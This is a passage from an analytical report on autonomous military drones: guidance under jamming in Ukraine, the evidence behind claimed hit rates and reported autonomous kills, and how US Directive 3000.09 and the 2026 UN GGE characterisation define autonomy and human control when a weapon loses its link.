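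The ministry's 500-metre requirement helps show how far away software could recognise targets in 2025. CSIS had reported an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres earlier, while the Ukrainian manufacturer put the limit below 500 metres in May 2025. The manufacturer may have had different equipment in mind, but its figure was probably closer to what most units had. If a kilometre had been normal in early 2025, the ministry would hardly have set half that distance as a test in late 2026. By September 2026, at least six companies could exceed the manufacturer's figure in a trial.

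The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Without the number for January, we can't tell whether these strikes are now common, and the increase could come entirely from launching more drones.

### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming of satellite navigation has also led to more navigation being done onboard the weapon. Ukrainian long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border, which takes 20 minutes at 180 kilometres an hour. According to CSIS, some of these drones use stored maps to help them follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, planned to avoid air defences.

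Navigation has become less of a limit for small aircraft too. Skydio's drones once had to stay below 30 metres to navigate by camera, because the software couldn't pick out enough features at greater heights to stay on course. The company raised the ceiling to 300 metres. In May 2025 Russia began mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that, according to Russian drone experts, navigates using stored maps and image recognition. Its operators still choose the target.

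None of this autonomy lets the software choose the target. The Lyutyi is a long-range Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route autonomously, but CSIS found that human operators mostly steer the final approach. They follow a plan of 15 to 20 pages that specifies the target and describes the flight minute by minute. Ukrainian officials would not say how the operators stay in contact with the drone at long range.

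### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The most quoted claim in this field is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It comes from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper, which supports it only with a sentence saying that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. The paper describes no trial or sample of missions and does not define success. The 70–80 per cent figure is therefore an estimate by interviewees, some of whom may sell guidance systems.

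The comparison may still be about right for some units, but it may overstate the gain for skilled pilots. The same paper says that most missions with cheap first-person-view drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, whereas highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Guidance might therefore raise a very good pilot's rate from 50 to 70 per cent, a much smaller gain than the headline figure. The paper also says that guidance makes success "three to four times more likely", which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent. If the starting rate were 10 per cent, success would be seven or eight times more likely.

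A bigger difficulty is what the percentages are percentages of. Terminal guidance starts only after a pilot has brought the drone close enough to mark a target, so the chance that a launched drone hits is

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(\text{reach and mark}) \times P(\text{hit} \mid \text{marked})$$

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 60 get close enough. Without guidance, a quarter of those 60 hit, or 15 drones. With guidance, three quarters hit, or 45. The unit could truthfully report a 75 per cent hit rate after marking, but comparing that with the old rate of 15 per cent per launch would make a threefold improvement look fivefold.

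If the 70 to 80 per cent refers to all launches, then at least 70 per cent of drones must have got close enough for a pilot to mark a target. That is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian manufacturer's statement in May 2025 that units struggled to bring quadcopters with this software within range of a target. He thought the software worked better on fixed-wing drones, so the high figure may come from those. It may also come from quiet sectors, or from counting only the drones that locked on. Nobody has published the data needed to explain the figure.

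"Hit" is also loosely defined here. Operators told CSIS that the drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that they will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weak spot, so a damaged tank may still drive away. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This matches the hit rates, but it isn't independent evidence, because a 12 per cent success rate already means an average of 8.3 drones per hit.

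### How many drones jamming brings down

Loss rates from jamming are even harder to establish. CSIS doesn't give one. It puts the success rate of ordinary missions at 10 to 15 per cent, so jamming can account for the failure of at most 85 to 90 per cent of them. But the paper also lists pilot error, the radio horizon and the difficulty of hitting a moving vehicle as causes, and it doesn't say how many failures each one caused. Pavlov and Hunder write only of "countless" drones that fell out of the sky.

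A drone pilot whose screen goes blank often can't tell whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a broken part. Some of the jamming comes from the pilot's own side. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi said, when he was commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

Electronic warfare accounted for about 44 per cent of the long-range Russian attack drones that Ukraine stopped in two months of mid-2025, according to Ukrainian figures relayed by The Standard. This figure measures interference with navigation, not with a control link, and comes from the side doing the jamming. It also excludes the drones that got through, so the share of all launches was lower.

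We can be confident that jamming caused heavy losses because two armies spent a great deal to get around it. Any precise percentage of small drones lost to jamming needs a named source and a stated method before anyone bases policy on it.

### Reports of drones that choose their own targets

Three assessments from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict one another. On 2 June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Around spring 2026, people who build and fly the drones said that truly autonomous weapons didn't exist yet. In June 2026, accounts emerged that Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers two years earlier with nobody in control.

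The June 2025 paper includes a report of autonomous target selection. A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed Russia using a group of six drones on 18 May, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. They reportedly found, classified and selected targets, and needed no operator to approve the strike. The same month, a Ukrainian company announced the first missions of a "mothership" that carries two attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said it could find and strike targets by itself.

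The institute called the autonomy of the mothership unclear, and the Russian case is no clearer. An expert can examine an enemy drone and find a good camera and a fast computer, but it is much harder to establish that no operator chose the target on a particular day. If the report is correct, though, Russia was launching roughly 900 to 1,500 such weapons a month, and "not at scale" is a judgement about the whole war, with its millions of drones.

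*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published by Euromaidan Press, draws on more than a dozen interviews with practitioners. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by Jack, said only "task-level autonomy" existed, such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. A colleague known as Walrus said both sides already had the full capability but didn't use it widely, and he expected more adoption within 18 months. They disagree mainly about whether something that works unreliably counts as existing, and less about the technology itself.

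Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said automatic decision-making was still missing. Her institute had also said "not yet" in 2025, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed tanks that pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, said its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration, this was a score the software attached to each vehicle. It doesn't measure how often the software is right or how often a weapon hits its target.

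Defenders have begun to disrupt target recognition as well as radio links. Stepanenko said that after Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, Russia applied different coats of paint to its aircraft and placed tyres on them to confuse software trained to recognise unaltered aircraft.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

These accounts go back to a New Scientist article by Matthew Sparkes, published on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Sparkes's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's August commentary, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), adds no new evidence.

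Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy on a military unit that had sent ten quadcopters to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He said they flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched the area and attacked whatever they recognised. The unit had no link to them and no video. Piloted drones sent afterwards found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

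Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, according to Головне в Україні's *No operator and no communication*, and his present company had no part in it, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that no recording of the attack exists and that nobody has published other proof. Kyiv had not officially confirmed the test by mid-August, according to Small Wars Journal. The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack.

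The inspection afterwards is the only physical evidence, and it is weak because artillery, mines and piloted drones were killing soldiers and destroying trucks along that front every day. An observer who found a body and a wreck in the search area would need pictures from just before the attack, or fragments of the right drone, to tell what had hit them.

Other outlets repeated the story with more certainty, including two that relied on the same interview. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said on 12 June that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, though it added "if true" two paragraphs later. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, called them the "first confirmed instance" of their kind.

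There are still reasons to take Kokhanovskyy's account seriously. The test he describes needed only what a quadcopter could already do in 2024, which was to follow waypoints, run a small recognition program and steer at whatever it matched. He was also admitting to something that Ukraine's own rules forbid, at an event that the Ukrainian embassy had organised. However, saying that full autonomy worked two years ago helps his case for relaxing those rules. He wants them relaxed while he builds a battery of 64 automated interceptor drones, and officials were already discussing such a change with defence companies.

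It is quite likely that somebody in Ukraine tried this. The report doesn't establish that these drones killed those soldiers.

It is also unclear why the test was not repeated. Kokhanovskyy blames the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, Anthony King of the University of Exeter argued that human control remains more effective at this stage of the war. The test result does little to settle the disagreement. At most three of the ten drones had reported hits, assuming a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, but three in ten would still be higher than the usual rate for piloted missions.

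### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The evidence for an earlier candidate for the first autonomous killing is a few lines in a March 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that works as a loitering munition, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. According to the panel, these weapons had been set up to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

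The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed people by itself, though many readers took its report that way. It didn't say which strikes were carried out by the Kargu-2 and which by ordinary armed drones, and "remotely engaged" would normally suggest an operator. The remark about data connections concerns what the weapon could do. A Kargu-2 with an autonomous mode can also attack while a person watches the video, and the panel identified no particular attack in which nobody was watching. Nor did it attribute any specific death to the weapon. Главком is fair in saying that the panel suggested possible autonomous use and that nobody has confirmed a death.

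It is hard to establish whether drones attacked autonomously in Libya and Bakhmut, and this problem will recur. A drone that attacks without a link sends back no video and may leave no operator's log, so more autonomous attacks will leave less evidence of their autonomy. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Reasons that would outlast the jamming

Jamming explains why onboard guidance spread when it did, but armies also want it because it reduces their need for trained pilots. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, but each still needs a trained pilot. Walrus pointed out that a single operator could direct autonomous drones against several targets at once, which matters to an army short of soldiers. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the guidance functions in half an hour to a day, so units depend less on scarce expert pilots.

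Speed is another reason for autonomy, above all in air defence, and so is a smaller crew. Both reasons would hold even with a perfect radio link. A Ukrainian developer has automated 95 per cent of the process of intercepting a Shahed, from launch to impact, according to the defence ministry, cited in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. The operator still selects the target. Kokhanovskyy's planned battery would need two people for 64 drones, cutting the crew by 70 to 80 per cent, and would also leave the final command to an operator.

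Ukraine's approval rule now does some of the work that weak software used to do. When a guidance system could barely follow a truck, commanders needed a pilot whatever the rules required. The six systems that passed the ministry's test need one less, and the limits that remain are uneven:

| Limit | When it bound | What loosened it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radios on fixed frequencies were easy to jam | From 2022 | Frequency switching and stronger transmitters, by 2024 | Strong jamming close to the target |
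| Pilots lost small drones just before impact | Mainly 2023 to 2025 | Fibre-optic cable from mid-2024; terminal guidance in large numbers from 2025 | Cables run out or snag; without one, a pilot must first get close enough to mark a target |
| Jamming blocked satellite navigation | Throughout the war | Cameras and stored maps, on some drones by 2024 | Fog, snow and featureless ground |
| Small drones recognised vehicles only at short range | About 300 metres at first; under 500 for one maker in May 2025 | Newer guidance systems; at least 500 metres in an official test by September 2026 | Performance in bad weather and unfamiliar terrain |
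| Guidance software lost moving vehicles | At least until May 2025 | Newer software; strikes on convoys from spring 2026 | No public failure rate |
| Russian drones had no Starlink | From February 2026 | Radio relays between drones, in use over Kyiv by September 2026 | A second drone has to stay in range |
| Software could not reliably choose targets alone | Still true in about spring 2026 | Unproven reports of use from 2024 on | Missed and mistaken targets; in Ukraine, a rule that a person must approve the strike |

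## How official definitions classify weapons that lose contact or follow a plan

A rule about autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons that its definition covers, and a drone that carries on by itself after jamming cuts the link to its pilot is hard to place in any definition. Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons mainly by the use that designers and commanders intend. The characterisation that the GGE agreed in September 2026 instead classifies them by what they can do, whether or not anyone plans to use that capability.

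### The sentence the Pentagon dropped

The first edition of the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage a target that an authorised person had not already selected. The department kept that wording when it updated titles and references in May 2017.

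The sentence does not appear in the plain-text copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) posted by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The copy is unofficial and omits some introductory material, but it includes the policy section, where the sentence used to be. The ban on picking new targets after losing contact therefore belongs to the 2012 edition, and the January 2023 replacement no longer states it in those terms. Sari (2026) and Lundgren and Wood (November 2026) were still citing the 2023 edition.

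The drafters may have deleted the sentence because they thought it redundant, but the policy section contains no explanation. Under the 2023 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids a special review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode. Unless one of a few narrow exemptions applies, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The 2012 edition had much the same effect, because senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside its standard conditions.

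The department may instead have wanted more room for weapons that keep working under jamming. Redundancy fits the text better as an explanation, since the approval that such a drone needs barely changed. But the deletion still removed a sentence about what a weapon does when its link fails, which testers could check by cutting the link on a range. They can't observe an intention that way, and a software fault could make a weapon select targets without anybody intending it.

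### When a weapon cannot keep within its limits

If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended, the 2023 edition also requires it to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This rule did not replace the deleted sentence, because the 2012 edition already had a narrower version that limited only time.

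The 2023 version also replaced the 2012 requirement that the weapon "seek" operator input with a requirement that it "obtain" that input. If a jammed weapon sought input and got no answer, the older wording left some doubt about whether it could go ahead, while the newer wording requires it to stop.

However, a lost link doesn't trigger the rule by itself. Suppose a commander gives a munition 30 minutes to search a square five kilometres on each side. If jamming cuts the link after 10 minutes, the munition is still within both limits and may attack for another 20 minutes. A commander who wants it to stop when the link is lost has to include contact with an operator as one of the constraints.

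Some weapons are exempt from senior review because a person supervises them, but jamming could put that exemption in doubt. One exemption, new in 2023, covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment, not people. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's glossary, a supervised weapon must let operators stop an engagement even if the system fails, and the listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. Read strictly, this would deny the exemption to an armed boat that operators can stop only over one radio link, unless the boat holds fire when the link fails. The department may have meant something looser, since it added in 2023 that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

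### A formation of tanks or a type of tank

Both editions describe a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 edition did not define the latter term, but the 2023 edition defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and adds that a particular model of tank does not count.

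A munition is semi-autonomous if an officer picks out a column of six tanks and launches it to hit whichever one it locks onto. The same munition, even with identical software, is autonomous if she launches it to attack any tank of that model in the district. The 2023 edition changed the 2012 edition's "human operator" to "operator", but Sari points out that the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a human still makes the choice.

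Fire-and-forget missiles are harder to classify. Some switch on their seeker, the sensor that homes in on a target, only after launch, and then lock onto an object without further contact. The directive classifies these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. The classification therefore depends on the crew's timing and aim as well as the missile.

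A simple model shows how quickly that probability can fall. After a time *t*, a vehicle moving at speed *v* may be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where the operator last saw it. A seeker that is sure to find it has to cover that whole circle. If other vehicles that the seeker would accept are scattered at random, with an average of *λ* per square kilometre, the chance that none of them is in the circle is

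$$P = e^{-\lambda \pi (vt)^2}$$

With one such vehicle per 10 square kilometres and a target moving at 36 kilometres an hour, the chance is 89 per cent after one minute, 36 per cent after three and 6 per cent after five. These figures are only illustrative, because real vehicles often keep to roads and rarely drive off at full speed the moment someone sees them. The directive sets no minimum probability or maximum flight time, so there is no definite point at which a missile fired at one vehicle becomes a weapon that searches for a class of vehicles.

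### Paragraph 25 and the chair's reading of it

The GGE's characterisation is in paragraph 25 of its final report, which UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Some accounts give the date as 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock that evening to keep the session formally within its last day.

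An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under a sub-paragraph, a system was still covered if a person had set the target's parameters, such as the type of gun to look for.

The final version, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, applies to any system "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with fatal results without its operator taking part. The sub-paragraph on target parameters now has a second sentence that makes an exception for a specific group of targets that people have determined. In the final week of talks, Spain described the two sentences as a package, one including systems and the other excluding them, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*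 (2026).

Ireland called the second sentence a loophole. The operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. The falling percentages in the missile example illustrate this. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and New Zealand supported the idea.

Delegates also argued about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", because under the second phrase a weapon might pick individual targets within a broader category. The difference could matter if an officer marks a column of ten vehicles that includes an ambulance, which the law of war protects under either wording. She has determined a specific group, but she may not have looked at every vehicle in it.

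The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and stated for the record that it means a group the attackers have chosen, not a class of targets. His example, a particular formation, is nearly the same as the Pentagon's, so the two texts agree on this point.

The definitions differ on capability. The chair said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows in the paragraph. The characterisation doesn't depend on what a system was designed to do or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals in those terms but had not adopted them, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland had opposed adding "designed to", which it saw as another loophole.

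Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes a 2025 draft in which "lethal" referred to the capacity to kill a person, so a weapon could count as lethal even if used only to damage objects. Paragraph 25 has a similar provision. A munition built to destroy radars is therefore not exempt just because its target is a machine, since people usually work beside radars.

The chair's statement has limited legal weight. He called paragraph 25 a working characterisation, and Türkiye stated for the record that it is descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. No delegation disputed his reading when he invited comments, but a government could still argue for a different reading when states start work on an instrument.

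### Five weapons under both texts

Neither text deals with these exact cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of each:

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Paragraph 25, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that a pilot steers all the way | Not autonomous. If the drone is itself the munition, the directive may not apply at all, since it excludes munitions that operators guide manually | Outside, unless the drone also has a mode for choosing targets |
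| A drone locked onto a tank that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside if it can attack only marked targets; unclear if it could also choose a tank by itself |
| A missile sent to coordinates | Semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target | Outside, because the missile finds a place and does not identify or select a target |
| A munition searching for a type of radar | Autonomous, because a type is not a specific target group | Inside, because people chose only a class |
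| A piloted drone that begins choosing targets when its link fails | Autonomous if designers or commanders intend it to work that way | Inside, even while the pilot is steering |

The missile's classification is the same under both texts, and so is the radar munition's, although a crew can change the munition's classification under the directive by how it uses the weapon. If the crew fires the munition at one radar it has already located, with no other radar within the seeker's view, the attack looks like an ordinary fire-and-forget shot.

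Paragraph 25 contains two tests that can conflict for the locked-on drone. The exception for a specific group depends on what people determined for a particular attack, while the rest of the paragraph depends on what the system can do. If the exception applies attack by attack, the same drone could fall outside the characterisation when a pilot marks a tank and inside it when nobody does. If capability always decides, a drone that can search for tanks stays inside however carefully its pilot marks them. New Zealand wanted the exception read narrowly, so that it would not free "such systems or uses" from other safeguards, but that wording fits both readings. The chair's insistence on capability supports the second, stricter reading.

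The directive's definitions overlap for the drone that changes behaviour when its link fails. They define an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with a target-selection mode that nobody plans to use fits both. If the plan includes using that mode, the policy section requires senior review, as it does for any weapon with both kinds of mode. The section is less clear about a drone whose manufacturer ships the same software to every customer and whose American users have switched the mode off. Those users could reasonably call it semi-autonomous, but under the chair's reading it would fall within paragraph 25.

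### Dormant modes and changed intentions

The capability test has an advantage in that case, because a government can't take a weapon out of the characterisation by promising to leave a mode switched off. But "capable" also has to be defined. A drone may have a target-selection mode that is running, one that is installed but disabled, or only a camera and processor that could run one after an update. The chair's reading clearly covers the first and seems to cover the second. Extending it to the third would cover a large share of modern drones, including cheap commercial ones that soldiers have armed. Excluding the third would allow a force to keep the software on a server and install it the night before an attack, so a weapon's capability can change as fast as its intended use.

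Outsiders would also struggle to verify whether a weapon has a dormant mode. An inspector can find the camera and the processor, but would probably need access to the software to find the mode. Türkiye stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

Lundgren and Wood consider the GGE's definition far too broad. They argue that many weapons designed to engage only objects can kill people, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. Campaigners reply that a broad definition only sets the scope within which states then write separate prohibitions and obligations, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged them to do. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Julien Thoni, president of the November 2026 conference, also expected the coming work to separate weapons that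 states can prohibit from those they can only regulate. A ship's missile defences could then fall within the definition and remain lawful.

That answers most of the objection if the later rules do make the separation. Until they do, any duty attached to the broad definition would also apply to interceptors that many states already rely on, which gives those states a reason to keep the duties weak. The agreed text has another weakness for a capability test. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to design and development, when engineers decide much of what a weapon will be able to do.

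An intended-use test is closer to how armed forces work, because commanders approve a weapon for certain missions, train crews for them and write procedures that keep a seeker pointed at the right target. The test also excludes the many drones that could run targeting software but never will. But the intended use can change without any visible change to the weapon.

To guard against this, the 2023 directive can require a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, target types, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially, or when a modification makes an ordinary weapon autonomous. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside the directive's standard conditions without approval. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition explicitly excluded the legal review from such waivers.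 The 2023 waiver clause omits that exclusion, although another provision still requires legal reviews.

The U.S. Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram a weapon's autonomy software quickly. This is sensible because some faults, such as one that makes a weapon attack tractors, need fast correction. But a force that can correct its weapons within hours can probably also give them a new list of targets in that time.

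These safeguards may be enough for a department controlling its own forces, since its officials can read the approvals and question the commanders. They offer little to a foreign government, which can do neither and has no say over waivers. A capability test is therefore more useful for a treaty, even if the test's boundary is uncertain. The deleted sentence from 2012 would be useful in either approach, because a tester can cut a drone's link and see what it does next. That test would still miss a disabled mode that a technician could switch on the next day.

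## Human control when nobody can reach the weapon

A weapon can fall within paragraph 25 and still be lawful. The texts under discussion in Geneva would let armed forces use many such weapons as long as people keep enough control over them. Whether forces could lawfully use one after jamming has cut the link would therefore depend largely on what counts as control in that situation.

The best-known answer is "meaningful human control". The British weapons campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on UK policy, which called for such control over individual attacks. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that somebody who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" excludes that person, but it doesn't specify how much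 more an operator has to know or do.

Boulanin and colleagues credit the idea of human control with shifting the debate from technology to the role of people. Because the idea is vague, diplomats could also support it while interpreting it differently. In 2025 the United States objected that states did not interpret such terms in the same way, and that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

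### Approving, intervening and planning

The narrowest reading requires a person to approve each attack. A different reading asks only that somebody can step in and stop it. The broadest one spreads control over everyone who designs the weapon, plans the mission and decides to launch. They give different results for the attacks on the gun beside the barn:

| Attack | Did a person approve it? | Can a person stop it? | Did people control it through design and planning? |
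|---|---|---|---|
| Operator steers the drone over a working link | Yes | Yes, until the last moments | Yes |
| Operator marks the gun, then the link fails | Yes | No | Yes, if the tracker stays on the gun |
| Drone flies to fixed coordinates without a link | Yes, before launch | No | Yes, if the information is recent |
| Drone searches for a type of gun without a link | Only the mission, not the target | No | Depends on the limits that planners set |

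A strict requirement that people be able to intervene after launch would rule out weapons that armies have long used lawfully, such as artillery shells, which nobody can recall. Requiring human approval is more lenient than it appears, because the approval can come many hours before impact.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Merel Ekelhof (2019) supported the broadest reading of human control by describing how armed forces already choose targets. Commanders set objectives, analysts build up a file on each target, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the damage, lawyers advise, and a commander approves the result. By the time a pilot takes off, most of the decisions are in the mission folder. The pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without ever seeing what it hits. If control required the last person in the chain to see and judge the target,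 this ordinary air strike would not count as under human control.

Ekelhof explains convincingly how control works in practice. Her account is a weaker argument for extending that practice, because when many people are involved, everyone may rely on somebody else's check. Many people handled the Minab target before the missiles hit the school.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control, whoever exercises it. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

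Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition mentions a communications link, so both can be applied when nobody can reach the weapon. A commander who wants to destroy the gun but spare a family has a reason to hold fire if the family comes home. The drone on a fixed route will behave the same way whether or not they come home, so it fails to track that reason. Tracing can fail even with a perfect link, if an operator approves targets every few seconds without knowing how the software finds them.

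An unreachable weapon can meet the tracking condition only if its own sensors register the facts that matter or those facts are unlikely to change before it strikes. Sensors can't register who is inside a house or whether a crew means to surrender. Planners therefore have to use such weapons in circumstances where little of importance can change.

### Limits set before launch

Under the legal test that Boulanin and colleagues worked out in 2020, a weapon's user must be reasonably certain about its effects in an attack and able to limit those effects as the law requires. A lost communications link rules out supervision, which is one way to meet the test. The user can still restrict the weapon's use, for example by target type, area and duration, and take measures to keep civilians out of the area.

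Restricting the weapon to a narrow target type reduces the number of objects that can set it off. A smaller area and a shorter duration reduce how many of those objects it encounters and leave less time for the scene to change. A limit on the number of engagements, which the Geneva drafts added to the list, reduces the damage an error can cause. A loitering munition can explode only once, so this limit matters mainly for drones that carry several missiles and for batches of munitions that a commander launches under one order.

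Suppose a drone with four missiles searches an area that, unknown to its commander, no longer contains any targets. It passes 40 harmless vehicles an hour, and its software wrongly accepts 2 per cent of them, so it makes an average of 0.8 mistakes an hour while it has missiles left. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack within *t* hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-0.8t}$$

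| Limits | Chance of at least one wrong attack | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours, four engagements | 91% | 2.3 |
| Three hours, one engagement | 91% | 0.9 |
| Ten minutes, four engagements | 12% | 0.1 |

The shorter time limit prevents most of the mistakes. The limit on engagements leaves the first mistake just as likely but prevents the rest. That is valuable if the software has a systematic fault, such as mistaking every tractor for a gun, because it would otherwise keep making the same mistake.

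According to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's September 2026 session, Norway described the limit on engagements as the number allowed before some kind of reauthorisation. If the communications link is lost, nobody can reauthorise the drone, so it has to stop after its last permitted engagement. A limit on engagements therefore becomes stricter when communications fail, while a limit on area or duration stays the same.

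### The control measures in the Geneva text

The GGE's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) turned these ideas into measures that states "should" take. They should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit its target types, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

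One measure in the draft was that states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" means that either feature is enough. A state could follow the draft with a weapon that shuts down only on command, even though jamming would block the command, or with one that ignores all commands and shuts itself down after six hours.

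Only self-deactivation works without a communications link, but a timer can't adjust to changing circumstances. If a weapon has a 30-minute timer and a family comes home after ten minutes, the family is at risk for the remaining 20. A command to deactivate the weapon could protect them at once if someone has noticed them and the link works.

Designers can combine a stop command with automatic disarming by having the weapon stay armed only while it receives a renewal signal, say every five minutes. An operator who sees the family can send a stop command, and jamming disarms the weapon within five minutes. An enemy can then protect a target by jamming, which is also a drawback of Oktenli's slow recovery rule. A treaty that replaced "and/or" with "and" would go further and exclude every autonomous weapon that has no receiver.

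Delegates rewrote much of this text in September, and the chair's summary of the final report mentions control measures without listing them. The adopted version may therefore differ from the December wording, which delegates had accepted provisionally. In the final week, Pakistan still spoke of human beings who "retain the ability to deactivate".

Much of that week's argument was about how firm the measures should be. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", and agreed with the United States and South Korea that not every measure applied in every situation. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations either. The ICRC replied that all of them were necessary and already very general, since the text set no maximum size for the area and no maximum duration. Two of the measures required only that users be able to do certain things.

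The chair's revised text also dropped the reference to the number of engagements, which the broader phrase "scale of operation" was meant to cover. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC were among those who asked for the reference to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase covered it but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. As the drone with four missiles illustrates, a limit on the number of engagements caps how many attacks a weapon can make, which limits on area and duration don't do.

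The final report requires "control and human judgment". Israel had objected to "human judgment and control" because the pairing could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan disliked the change because "control" without the word "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. That loss matters most for weapons nobody can reach, because a commander who can't watch a weapon and correct some of its unexpected behaviour has to rely on having predicted what it would do.

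### A map with limits for each area

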